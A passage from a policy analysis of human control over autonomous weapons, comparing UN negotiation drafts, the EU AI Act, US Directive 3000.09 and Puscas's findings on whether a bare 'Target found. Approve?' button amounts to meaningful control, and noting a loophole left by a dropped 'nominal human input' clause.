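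Most of these provisions recommend what states "should" do without obliging them to do it. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate complains that negotiators deleted important paragraphs from the final report after last-minute demands by a few delegations. The chair nevertheless describes the report as requiring "control and human judgment". Turkey's delegate, in another United Nations transcript, accepts the text on the understanding that it doesn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The experts therefore start drafting from an agreed phrase, while delegations still disagree about what it requires of an operator or an interface.

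Puscas's 2022 findings for the UN's disarmament research institute are more specific about what makes an interface useful, though they are not rules. An interface is an effective means of control only if operators can achieve their goals with it and have adequate training. Both conditions become harder to meet as weapons become more complex. If a weapon continues to learn after deployment, operators also need further training, because their understanding of it can go out of date.

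### Would a bare approval button be enough?

A weapon might find a target and show its operator one line of text, "Target found. Approve?", with yes and no buttons. The operator couldn't see the target, check why the weapon chose it or recall the weapon after approval.

| Text | What it asks for that the button lacks | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (applied to a comparable civilian system) | Ways to detect anomalies, interpret and reverse the output, and halt the system safely | No |
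| Directive 3000.09 | Feedback on status and clear procedures for deactivation | No |
| UN draft of December 2025 | An understandable interface, timely deactivation or self-deactivation, and limits on use | No, if the draft covers the weapon |
| Puscas's findings | A display that lets operators achieve their goals, and adequate training | No |

The button fails for different reasons. A supplier could argue that Article 14 requires only proportionate measures, but it would be hard to argue that a person can oversee a system whose output they can't interpret. The button might provide more human involvement at the moment of firing than the American directive requires, but its lack of feedback rules it out.

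The UN case is more complicated because the button could affect whether the weapon counts as autonomous. Sari quotes the definition in the September 2026 report, which covers a system that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A weapon that physically can't fire until someone presses the button arguably falls outside that definition. Puscas similarly writes that a weapon isn't autonomous as such if it presents a target to an operator, who then decides whether to attack.

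Negotiators had noticed this problem. A July 2024 draft also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". In its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), Article 36, the group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", supported this sentence as a protection against loopholes. The sentence is missing from the December 2025 draft.

An understanding that the chair recorded shortly before the experts adopted their report may close part of the gap. Under it, the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. A weapon that can also fire by itself would then count as autonomous even if its users always switch the approval step on. But if the approval step is a fixed part of the weapon, any new limits on area, duration and deactivation might not apply. Existing humanitarian law still would, but the operator might know as little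 about the target as if the weapon had chosen it and fired by itself.
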